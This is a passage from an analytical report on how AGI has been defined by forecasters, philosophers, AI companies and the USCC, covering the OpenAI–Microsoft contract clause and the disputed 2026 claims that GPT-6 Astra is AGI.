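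The hardest milestone doesn't have the latest forecast date, so the definitions alone don't explain the dates. AI Impacts' high-level machine intelligence covers every task, including physical ones, and requires the machines to be cheaper than people. The Institute's AGI leaves out physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks in each occupation and can cost several times as much as a person. It is stricter in that it compares the AI with a strong human performer and requires a product that customers can buy. Overall it looks easier to achieve, yet the Institute's experts give 2050 and AI Impacts' researchers gave 2042. The two surveys had different respondents and methods, which probably affected the dates at least as much as the definitions did.

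After reviewing the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly argues that ambiguous definitions cause some of the disagreement, but that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

A small poll also suggests that people can read the same definition of AGI and reach opposite verdicts. The publication Cybernews gave 103 researchers a definition of AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 per cent thought such a system already exists, 24.3 per cent expected one within two years, and 3.9 per cent thought it impossible. The respondents may have disagreed because they had to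 decide for themselves what counts as "a wide range" and "well-trained", though the sample is too small to show much about the field as a whole.

### Driving to the Bay Area

People can agree on a goal while disagreeing about when they will reach it. In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared pursuing AGI to driving towards the San Francisco Bay Area, a destination that is clear from far away and that people dispute only when they arrive.

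A vague definition of AGI does little harm while the doubt about what counts is small compared with how far away AGI is. A driver leaving Chicago for the Bay Area can head west and estimate her journey about right without knowing whether Santa Cruz is part of it. In 2016, when researchers put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away, a few years' doubt about what would count hardly affected what anyone should do next.

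This is a good answer to the complaint about vagueness, but only while AGI is far off. By the middle of 2026 the earlier Metaculus date was about two years away, and Chen and his colleagues had already announced in *Nature* that AGI was here. Once the driver has reached Santa Cruz, the exact border matters a great deal if a client has promised to pay her on arrival in the Bay Area. Companies have signed contracts that similarly depend on the arrival of AGI.

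The comparison also assumes that everyone is driving in the same direction, which is true for many definitions. A machine that outperforms the best person at every task also outperforms the median person at every task, just as someone driving to San Francisco from the east passes Oakland first.

Other definitions don't line up like this. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention two tests. In one, from Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, a machine has to turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months. In the other, from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to go into an average American home and make coffee. A company could make great progress on the first without getting any closer to the second. As a rough test, if meeting one definition guarantees meeting the other, people disagree only about how much a machine must be able to do. If neither guarantees the other, people may need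 to pursue different kinds of research to meet them.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used several families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions that rank systems by level of capability, compare a machine's psychological profile with a person's, or measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. It could not be judged under economic definitions because there was not enough evidence about how much labour the systems replace.

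Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight. Different verdicts also don't prove that the definitions describe different goals, since a strict and a lenient standard for the same goal would also produce different verdicts. The difference between performance and learning is stronger evidence. A system could do a job well because it had seen millions of examples, and still be slow to learn a new job.

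A defender of Irving's comparison could reply that the routes to different kinds of AGI may be mostly the same, because a better general-purpose system might help with investing, research and even coffee-making. That may turn out to be true, but it is a prediction about the technology, and people who disagree with it have good reason to ask which kind of AGI somebody means, long before any is built.

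### The case for demoting the term

If people use "AGI" to mean several different goals, they could stop treating AGI as a goal. *Unsocial Intelligence* gives a philosophical argument for being wary of that goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call intelligence a "thick" concept, a philosopher's term for one that both describes and evaluates. Calling somebody healthy, for example, describes their body and also says that it is in a good state, so researchers who decide how to measure health are partly deciding what is good for people.

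The same happens with AGI. Someone who defines it by paid work treats unpaid work as less valuable, and someone who leaves out physical tasks ranks mental work above manual work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard these as political and social choices. They object to experts presenting them as technical ones and want a wider range of people to help make them.

In 2025 Blili-Hamelin and a larger group argued in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the term creates an illusion of consensus. They said researchers should instead pursue several goals and state each one specifically.

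Some forecasters already use narrower milestones. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than do without it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that governments should rethink their assumptions if AI systems can independently complete software projects that last several weeks, or if they automate more than half of AI research.

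These milestones are easier to discuss than AGI, but they have problems too. Lifland and colleagues had been using the length of coding tasks an AI can complete to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. They now say it is unclear what length would be enough, or whether any finite length would be.

A list of specific milestones can also miss what people are worried about. If a government tracks programming, medical diagnosis and truck driving separately, and a different narrow system passes each test, it still has no word for the quite different situation in which a single system can do all three jobs and probably the next one too. People who want to prepare for that situation need a name for it, even a rough one.

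One can accept the argument from values and still keep the term AGI. Deciding which tasks matter involves values, but whether a machine can do them is a question of fact. Similarly, deciding what blood pressure counts as "high" involves a judgement about acceptable risk, but a nurse can still measure the pressure. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that it is not a flaw for a definition to involve values. Their 2024 argument is a good reason to state whose priorities a definition reflects, which is a smaller change than giving up the goal.

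### Phlogiston and word processors

Vallor's objection is more fundamental, because she doubts that the term refers to anything. She compares general intelligence to phlogiston and to the aether, the invisible medium that physicists once thought carried light. Scientists abandoned both ideas when better theories made them unnecessary. Vallor thinks the idea of general intelligence is now unnecessary too, because researchers can use a range of separate capabilities to explain whatever it used to explain.

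The physicist who writes 4gravitons supports this with examples from computing. Computers differ in memory, speed and the algorithms they run, and we can describe those differences without an extra ingredient called general intelligence. People often rely on heuristics, quick methods that work well enough much of the time, but no heuristic is good for every problem.

But the physicist thinks AGI makes sense as a product, and compares it to the word processor. Handling words isn't a single capability either. Typewriters could already do some of it, and people still earn a living by writing. Yet everyone knows what a word processor is, and word processors transformed offices that had once employed many people, mostly women, to do the work by hand, even though they didn't take over everything a secretary did in the 1960s. On this view, AGI would be a technology that does enough of people's mental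 work that hiring people for it no longer makes economic sense.

This answers Vallor's comparison fairly well. Chemists no longer needed phlogiston once they could explain burning without it, but a product doesn't have to explain anything. The reply does depend on the tasks being automated together. The physicist thinks they might be, because a decent number of intellectual tasks seem to come bundled together. If they aren't, firms might automate translation one year and tax returns five years later, with unrelated systems. The economy could then change just as much without any machine that deserved the name AGI.

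Vallor's point still matters for predictions about what comes after AGI. People who think of general intelligence as a single quantity can easily imagine a machine with vastly more of it and conclude that it could do anything. The word-processor comparison doesn't support that conclusion, since improving a word processor wouldn't enable it to cook. The physicist also accepts this, and warns against simply extrapolating the idea of general intelligence to future machines.

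### A dispute that evidence may not settle

Treating AGI as an economic term wouldn't stop people from arguing about when to apply it. The philosopher W. B. Gallie held that disputes over some concepts never end, and he called these concepts "essentially contested". Democracy is a standard example. Two people can agree on every fact about a country's elections, courts and newspapers and still disagree about whether it is a democracy, without either being confused. The word expresses approval as well as describing a system of government, and the two people care about different parts of what it covers.

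Aguilera Briones finds several of the same features in "intelligence", and therefore in "general intelligence". People use the word to praise as well as to describe, it covers many different things, and new cases can change how people apply it. The rival camps also know that others use it differently, and they use this to their advantage. If the comparison is right, better machines won't be enough to end the argument, because people can agree about what a machine does and still disagree about which of its abilities matter.

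Gallie also required the rivals to share an exemplar, an example they all accept as the real thing. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets this condition. The obvious candidate is the human mind, but Gopnik denies that people have general intelligence, so at least some disputants would reject it. Without a shared exemplar, they might simply be using one word for several things, a more ordinary problem that separate names could fix.

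The prediction of endless dispute is also too strong for extreme cases, such as a machine that beats the best humans at every task. In less extreme cases, people can agree on a meaning for a particular purpose without agreeing on the concept. Philosophers and economists still argue about what poverty is, but governments set poverty lines, and officials can count the people below them.

Aguilera Briones's own proposal is of this kind. A government that has to act on a definition of AGI should ask who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system qualifies, whether outsiders can check, and who may change the definition later. A company with a financial stake in the verdict may still write a good definition, but it has the same conflict of interest as a manufacturer that writes the safety standard for its own products.

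## How have AI companies defined AGI, and what happened when they used the definition?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had a financial stake in whether AGI had been reached for nearly seven years. Its partnership with Microsoft, begun in July 2019, gave Microsoft rights only to pre-AGI technology. The two companies therefore had to agree on what AGI was, and they started with a sentence OpenAI had written for a different purpose.

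### What the companies wrote

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

OpenAI hasn't always used these words. Two of its founders, Brockman and Sutskever, wrote "automated systems" instead in *The OpenAI Mission*. This is a weaker requirement, since a dishwasher is automated but not highly autonomous. A 2024 version of OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work.

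Demis Hassabis defines AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can, a definition that also leaves out the economy. His company's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025) sets a slightly lower bar, requiring AGI to be at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, avoids the term AGI because he finds it imprecise and full of science-fiction associations. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) instead describes "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and writing. It would work through a computer, as a remote employee does, and could spend days or weeks on a task without supervision. It would have no body, but it could operate robots and laboratory equipment.

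| Wording | Comparison human | Task set | Performance bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | "humans", level not given | most economically valuable work | outperforms them, with high autonomy |
| OpenAI's *Our vision* | "humans", level not given | not given | "generally smarter" |
| Hassabis | humans, level not given | pretty much any cognitive task | can do it |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 page | humans, level not given | most cognitive tasks | at least as capable |
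| Amodei | a Nobel Prize winner | most relevant fields, and work done through a computer | smarter, and 10 to 100 times as fast |

Only Amodei says how good the comparison human is. A machine could meet the Charter's definition but not his if it outdid ordinary clerks, drivers and cooks but fell well short of a Nobel laureate. Conversely, if more than half of all valuable work is physical, a brilliant machine with no robots to control would meet Amodei's definition of powerful AI but not OpenAI's definition of AGI. So neither definition is just a stricter version of the other.

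### "Most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's economic wording settles some of what "everything a human can do" leaves open. It covers only economically valuable work, so the machine doesn't have to fall in love, and "most" lets it fail at some jobs. "Outperform" means that equalling people isn't enough. "Highly autonomous" excludes a program that drafts excellent contracts but needs a lawyer to tell it what to do next. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* treats breadth and autonomy as the two parts of the definition. It judges that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has moved further towards autonomy than any of the company's earlier models.

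The wording is less clear about whose work counts. Suppose an economy has 60 builders, cleaners and carers who each earn $30,000 a year, and 40 office workers who each earn $90,000. A machine that outperforms people at all the office work and none of the rest can do 40 per cent of the work if we count by workers, but two-thirds if we count by wages. "Most economically valuable work" could refer to either measure. Counting by wages gives more weight to what rich people and rich countries pay for.

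The Charter doesn't specify whether physical work counts, and the same example shows why that matters. If "work" means only desk work, this machine has outperformed people at all of it. The demonstrations at Astra's launch were mostly of desk work. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), they included formatting a legal contract and booking a tennis court, and OpenAI said the model could also lay out a circuit board and fill in a draft tax return.

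OpenAI's definition also doesn't give a year for measuring economically valuable work. Togelius's point about monks and typesetters applies here, with the added difficulty that automation changes prices. When machines can do a job cheaply, employers no longer pay a person's wage for it, so the job makes up a smaller share of economically valuable work. A company's machines could keep improving and still be unable to do the work that people are paid for. Fixing the list of jobs and their wages at a given year would avoid this.

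The definition also leaves out cost. An AI accountant that did better work than any human at ten times the fee would meet the definition, but firms would go on hiring human accountants. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the Astra launch that customers should look at the price per completed task. Price per task would be a sensible addition to the definition.

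Gaps like these are normal in a mission statement. A charity that promises to end hunger doesn't need to define hunger in calories. The gaps become a problem when another company's rights depend on the wording.

### The clause

In 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and provided computing power in return for access to its technology, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. The contract became public years later as an exhibit in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

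This is almost the Charter's sentence, with "a system" in place of "systems". The difference could have mattered in court. If OpenAI had built one program for law, another for accounting and a hundred more for other jobs, the programs together might have met the Charter's definition, but Microsoft could have argued that no single system met the contract's.

OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI. VentureBeat reported that such a system would then be excluded from Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. With this clause, OpenAI wanted to keep a potentially world-changing technology from ending up with a single profit-driven company. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* adds that people laughed at the clause at the time.

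The arrangement was reasonable for an event that both sides thought was remote. But OpenAI's board would be applying the company's own definition to its own product, and deciding that the product was AGI would free OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft, its main investor. The board belonged to a non-profit with a duty to humanity, which was some protection against a self-serving decision. That duty did little to protect Microsoft, because the board could have put it first and still decided to end those obligations.

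### One hundred billion dollars

In 2023, when Microsoft invested a further $10 billion, the companies added a second test, called "Sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits investors were entitled to. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Microsoft's own maximum was $92 billion at the time. The Information had earlier reported a total maximum of about $100 billion for OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft.

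After that earlier report, from December 2024, people joked that AGI now meant a large amount of money. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the key sentence, in which AGI would be achieved "only when" OpenAI had systems that could generate those profits. The companies had not disclosed the 2023 agreement, and accounts differ on whether the profit test replaced the original definition or added to it.

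The test makes more commercial sense than the jokes about it suggest, and a lawyer could explain its rationale in court without mentioning intelligence. OpenAI had a "capped-profit" structure, which limited how much early investors could receive. Once its technology could earn enough to pay them everything they were owed, they would have less reason to keep controlling it.

Profit has serious faults as a definition of AGI, however. It depends on competitors as well as on the machine. Suppose a system costs $50 billion a year to run and does work that customers value at $300 billion a year. A company that had the only such system might charge $200 billion and make $150 billion. If several companies had equally good systems, competition might push the total price down to $60 billion, leaving $10 billion for all of them to share, even though the systems would be no less capable.

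A narrow product can also be extremely profitable. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising. The reported threshold was cumulative, so a product that made $5 billion a year would reach it in twenty years without improving. If the test required actual profit, a system that did most of the world's work but was given away free would never reach it.

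But OpenAI didn't have to earn the $100 billion, only to have AI that could. An earlier article in The Decoder missed this distinction when it concluded that reaching the threshold could take many years because OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. A system can meet the test long before it has earned the money, but someone has to forecast its prices, costs and competitors, so the $100 billion figure loses the precision that made it attractive. This is presumably why the agreement required Microsoft to approve the method of calculation.

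### Altman's doubts and Nadella's test

By mid-2025, Microsoft wanted the clause removed, and was withholding its approval for OpenAI's planned restructuring partly for that reason. The Decoder reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was suggesting that AGI was within sight. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed a much harder test for AGI, that the world economy be growing by 10 per cent a year.

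At that rate the economy would double in just over seven years, so a machine that caused such growth would be important. But growth depends on how people use a technology as well as on what it can do. Hospitals, courts and banks might take a decade to adopt a machine that could already do most of their work. By Nadella's test, the machine would not be AGI until they did.

OpenAI would gain if AGI was declared early and Microsoft if it was declared late, and each chief executive favoured the view that suited his company. Both may have been sincere, but the definition was loose enough to support either view. The negotiators also considered replacing AGI with "artificial superintelligence", which would have postponed the end of Microsoft's rights without making it any clearer what would end them.

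Meanwhile, Altman, who heads the company with the best-known economic definition of AGI, was losing interest in the term. The Decoder quotes him calling it "not a super useful term" in August 2025. He told CNBC that companies and individuals use several definitions, and that one of them, an AI that does a significant amount of the world's work, is a problem because work keeps changing. Togelius makes a similar objection.

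OpenAI had already moved away from the idea that AGI would arrive at a single moment. In a March 2025 post, the company described the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". Two months after Altman's remark, OpenAI signed a new agreement with Microsoft in which much depended on identifying the first AGI.

Gradual change and a fixed trigger are compatible, although The Decoder calls the combination ironic. Children grow up gradually, but the law makes them adults on a particular birthday. This works because age is easy to measure and nobody has to judge maturity. A contract about AGI has no similarly easy measure to use.

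### An independent panel

Under the agreement that Microsoft (2025) announced in October of that year, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. The verdict would affect several of Microsoft's rights in different ways:

- OpenAI would go on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* put the share at roughly 20 per cent.
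- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its Azure cloud service's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers, would last until AGI.

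About $2 billion of every $10 billion in OpenAI's revenue depended on the panel's verdict, but the companies had already reduced the effects a verdict could have. Microsoft could no longer lose access to the models, and it was now free to pursue AGI on its own or with others. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, the resulting models would have to stay within limits on the computing power used to train them. An auditor can check whether a model meets such a limit, though this indicates little about how capable the model is.

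The panel removed a conflict of interest, since OpenAI would no longer be the only judge of its own product, but it did not make the definition clearer. Transformer noted that it was unclear how the panel would work or what definition it would use.

When courts apply loose words such as "reasonable", judges can compare the new case with centuries of decided ones, and appeal courts can correct their mistakes. The panel would have been deciding the first case of its kind, with billions of dollars at stake, and two sets of experts could have reached opposite verdicts in good faith.

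In February 2026 the companies stated jointly that the contractual definition and process had not changed, but two months later they replaced the agreement, before the panel had made a decision. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

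The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and The Verge both took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause was no longer in force. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts, also concluded that the condition no longer applied. Brockman confirmed in September that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger.

There is some evidence that the definition failed because it was too vague. The companies kept adding ways to avoid relying on the original sentence, first a test based on profits and then a panel, and finally settled on dates and a cap that anyone can check. But they also had other reasons to renegotiate, so a perfectly clear definition might not have saved the clause. OpenAI wanted to sell through other cloud providers, and Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

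The Information reported that AGI was central to Musk's claim that OpenAI had violated its charitable mission, although it rarely came up directly at the trial. The judge reassured jurors that "this isn't a technical case". The court could apparently hear arguments about whether OpenAI had broken its promises without first deciding what counts as AGI.

### Announcing that it has arrived

People in the technology industry were announcing AGI well before Astra. In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, a former director of research there, published *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* in the magazine Noema. They argued that the leading language models already had the most important part of AGI, generality. The models could handle many topics, tasks and languages, and follow instructions for tasks that nobody had specifically trained them to do. They admitted that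 the models had many flaws, and compared them to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though it was primitive by later standards.

One can reject this argument, but it at least rests on a stated standard, under which a system counts as AGI if it can do many kinds of tasks, even at a low level of skill.

In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman defined AGI as an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion, and asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, when it would arrive. Huang replied that AI could do this now, and that he thought we had achieved AGI. He pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company had to last, and he imagined an AI producing an app that billions of people used for a short time. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.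 A system that could produce a brief hit but not a lasting company would not seem to meet the definition of AGI as the ability to do everything a human can, because people have built lasting companies.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Reports differ on how much Greg Brockman claimed for it. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said the model qualifies as AGI. Axios reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Business Standard notes that the company did not formally claim to have reached AGI in its launch materials.

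When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes the exchange from The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and takes the reply as an admission that AGI has become a marketing term. That may be too cynical, because a person can sincerely believe a goal matters without being able to say exactly when they have reached it. But if AGI is a "spiritual concept", evidence can't refute a claim to have reached it.

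Less than a year earlier, a declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, and a positive verdict would have ended the revenue share. By September, a declaration had no effect on the contract with Microsoft. OpenAI therefore had one less financial reason to declare AGI too early, but it also no longer had to convince a sceptical partner or an outside expert that the declaration was true.

Brockman did offer something like a criterion. According to Fortune (2026), he thinks the AGI era could begin when an AI can use a computer as a person does, an idea he has been considering since 2015. This can't be the whole criterion, because by that measure the era would have begun before Astra and at another company. Anthropic offered a trial version of computer use in 2024, and Perplexity, another AI company, built a similar system in February 2026.

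Over the following weekend, Huang posted that "AGI has arrived". Brockman shared the post and added that the AGI era was beginning, and that people could date it from Astra, the model before it or the next one. His position is consistent if AGI is a gradual change, as OpenAI had been arguing since 2025. But no test of Astra could show him to be wrong, because he allows that the era might start with a different model.

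Huang's post was also an advertisement for his products. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reported that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. Huang's claim could still be true, but his commercial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* notes that he had recently called the term effectively meaningless.

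### What the AGI Society found

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, looked for that evidence. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026) found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society couldn't check their claims against their own criteria, so it compared Astra with tests that other people had proposed.

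The society's long list begins with Turing's test of conversation and includes Wozniak's coffee test and the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord's Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain from the way they built it. It also includes measures of how long a task an AI can complete alone, Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grading scheme, and benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars. For Turing's and Bringsjord's tests, the society could cite evidence only from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other abilities.

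Astra's results were uneven. OpenAI reported that it solved 97.6 per cent of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, it scored 72.6 per cent. It scored lower on two tests that are closer to office work: 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, where the model has to complete a multi-step workflow by itself. ARC Prize, which tested Astra on unfamiliar game-like puzzles with no instructions, cautioned that even near-perfect scores on those puzzles weren't proof of AGI.

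The society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations that describe how fluids move. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and OpenAI had used Astra to put it into a form that a computer could check. If AGI has to be a single system, the proof can't count towards the case that Astra is AGI.

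None of these figures directly shows whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition. "Outperform humans" requires a comparison, and a score of 41.4 per cent would be worse than skilled office workers if they would get 90 but better if they would get 30. The score does make Brockman's belief harder to accept, because so much paid work consists of multi-step workflows. OpenAI designed its GDPval benchmark to measure performance on economically valuable work, but TechRepublic noticed that the company had left it out of Astra's launch materials. A good GDPval result wouldn't have proved the claim, but it would have been the most relevant evidence OpenAI could offer.

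### Marcus, Brundage and the ten tasks

Marcus made a similar but angrier complaint about Huang. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* quotes him as saying that Huang gave no evidence or definitions, and that this felt like an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus then applied a list of ten tasks and judged that Astra could do only one or two.

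Marcus had written the list with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, for a bet they made at the end of 2024. The question was whether AI would be able to do at least eight of these by the end of 2027:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its plot and jokes, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about its plot, characters and their motives.
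3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious invented facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
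8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, with little or no human help.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help.
10. Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Unlike Huang and Brockman, Marcus and Brundage committed to a list long before anyone had built the system to be judged. The AGI Society includes the list in its comparison and describes eight successes as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, which is a more modest claim than a definition.

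The list does hold machines to the standards of very different people. Most adults can follow a film, but hardly anyone could win a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. Even a machine that did the other seven tasks perfectly would need to reach prize-winning standard in at least one of these three to pass, and almost no human would pass the same test. So when Marcus says that Astra falls short by "conventional definitions", he is using a stricter test than many of the definitions in circulation, including Google DeepMind's.

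His count of one or two is also his own judgement, and he isn't neutral because he is one side of the bet. Several of the tasks would take a lot of work to mark, because an examiner would have to check many examples to decide whether a system met conditions such as "reliably" and "without inventing cases". The tenth task is probably among those nearest to completion, given how OpenAI says it used Astra on the Navier–Stokes proof. But that was a single proof, and the bet covers arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature.

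## How have commissions and other official bodies defined general intelligence in machines?

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked the US Congress to fund a race to AGI. Congress had created the commission in 2000 to advise it on how trade with China affects national security. Unlike OpenAI and Microsoft, the commissioners had no revenue that depended on the definition of AGI. But they wanted public money and special purchasing powers for the effort, so someone would eventually have to know what counted as success.

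### One sentence, two bars

The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners voted to approve, makes a race to AGI the first of its 32 recommendations. It calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program", after the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The government would sign multiyear contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give the supplies they need a "DX rating". Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, explains that this rating would give the government priority for every AI chip Nvidia sells and for many other goods, including industrial transformers. The rating wouldn't let the government seize private property.

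The commissioners describe AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and add in the same sentence that these systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Matching people and surpassing the cleverest of them are different goals. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely asks which of the two the commissioners mean, and he thinks it isn't clear what achieving their goal would involve.

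The sentence is a little clearer than Lovely suggests. The commissioners joined the two standards with "and", so a machine has to meet both. The first standard is therefore redundant, because any machine that meets the second also meets the first.

On this reading, the commissioners' definition is harder to meet than superintelligence, because it covers "every task" and superintelligence usually allows a few exceptions. It may even be impossible to meet. A person who plays noughts and crosses perfectly never loses, and a machine can't do better than that. It could play faster or more cheaply, but the commissioners don't mention speed or cost.

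They may have meant the second half as a consequence of the first. A system as good as the best mathematician at mathematics and the best translator at translation would be more capable overall than either, because neither could do the other's job as well. That is sensible as a point about breadth, but the system would only equal the mathematician at mathematics, so it still wouldn't surpass the sharpest minds "at every task".

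If Congress had funded the programme, an official who read the 2026 announcement in *Nature* that AGI had arrived might have concluded that the race was over, using a generous version of the first bar. An official who used the second would have kept spending. The original Manhattan Project could test its success in July 1945 by seeing whether its bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert.

In the meantime, though, officials could award the contracts and use the DX rating for years without knowing what AGI was, because the contracts would go to leading AI companies and the rating would cover items "in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". They would need the definition when somebody asked whether the programme had worked, or whether China had reached AGI first.

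### "Surpass" or "usurp"?

Quotations of the second bar differ. Fox News and Lovely have "surpass", while The Washington Times (2024) and Ball have "usurp".

The USCC published its definition with both "surpass" and "usurp", so quotations with either word are accurate. The printed report uses "surpass" in its executive summary and in its technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The commission's web page, *Recommendations*, uses "usurp" and is probably the source of the quotations with that word.

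To usurp someone is to take their place, and a machine can take a worker's place by being cheaper without being any better. Read literally, "usurp" would turn a comparison of ability into a prediction about who gets the work. It is more likely a slip, since people don't normally speak of usurping a mind at a task. The printed version, which the commissioners submitted to Congress, uses "surpass", so that is the safer reading.

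The difference in wording also weakens one of Ball's arguments. He thought the recommendation read like an insertion, partly because a phrase such as "usurp the sharpest human minds" didn't sound like the rest of the report, but the printed wording is less peculiar.

### A recommendation without an argument

A better reason for Ball's suspicion was that he found no mention of AGI anywhere else in the nearly 800-page report, although one chapter covers competition with China over AI in some detail. Lovely found a handful of mentions, all in passages recommending the race. Ball tentatively concluded that some of the report's writers had floated the idea to see how the public would react.

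Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, later told Axios that he "put this idea on the table" with his colleagues. So the proposal did start with an individual and not with the commission's general study of AI. But he raised it openly with the other commissioners, and they all voted for the report, so it seems nobody added it without their knowledge.

The report's lack of evidence that China is racing to build AGI is a more serious fault than its clumsy definition, and the two faults are connected. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but Lovely says the report contains no evidence for this. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, but its target was an industry worth 1 trillion yuan, which Lovely regards as an ordinary plan for industrial growth.

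Whether Helberg was right depends partly on what he meant by AGI. If AGI only has to match people across a broad range of mental tasks, any company that keeps improving a general chatbot is moving towards it, and China has several such companies. If AGI has to outperform the most capable people at everything, a plan for a large and profitable AI industry is poor evidence of a race to build it. A reader of the commissioners' sentence can accept evidence of a race to the lower goal and feel the alarm appropriate to the higher one.

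Kuiken and Randall Schriver, the commission's vice-chair, explained the recommendation to Axios in early 2025. Kuiken said that everyone seemed to be heading for AGI and that it was critical for the United States to get there first. He pointed out that the government had built the atomic bomb and reached the Moon through contracts with industry, and said the commission had left the details to the executive branch. When asked about losing control of such a system, he agreed there were risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. Schriver worried more about complacency than about light regulation.

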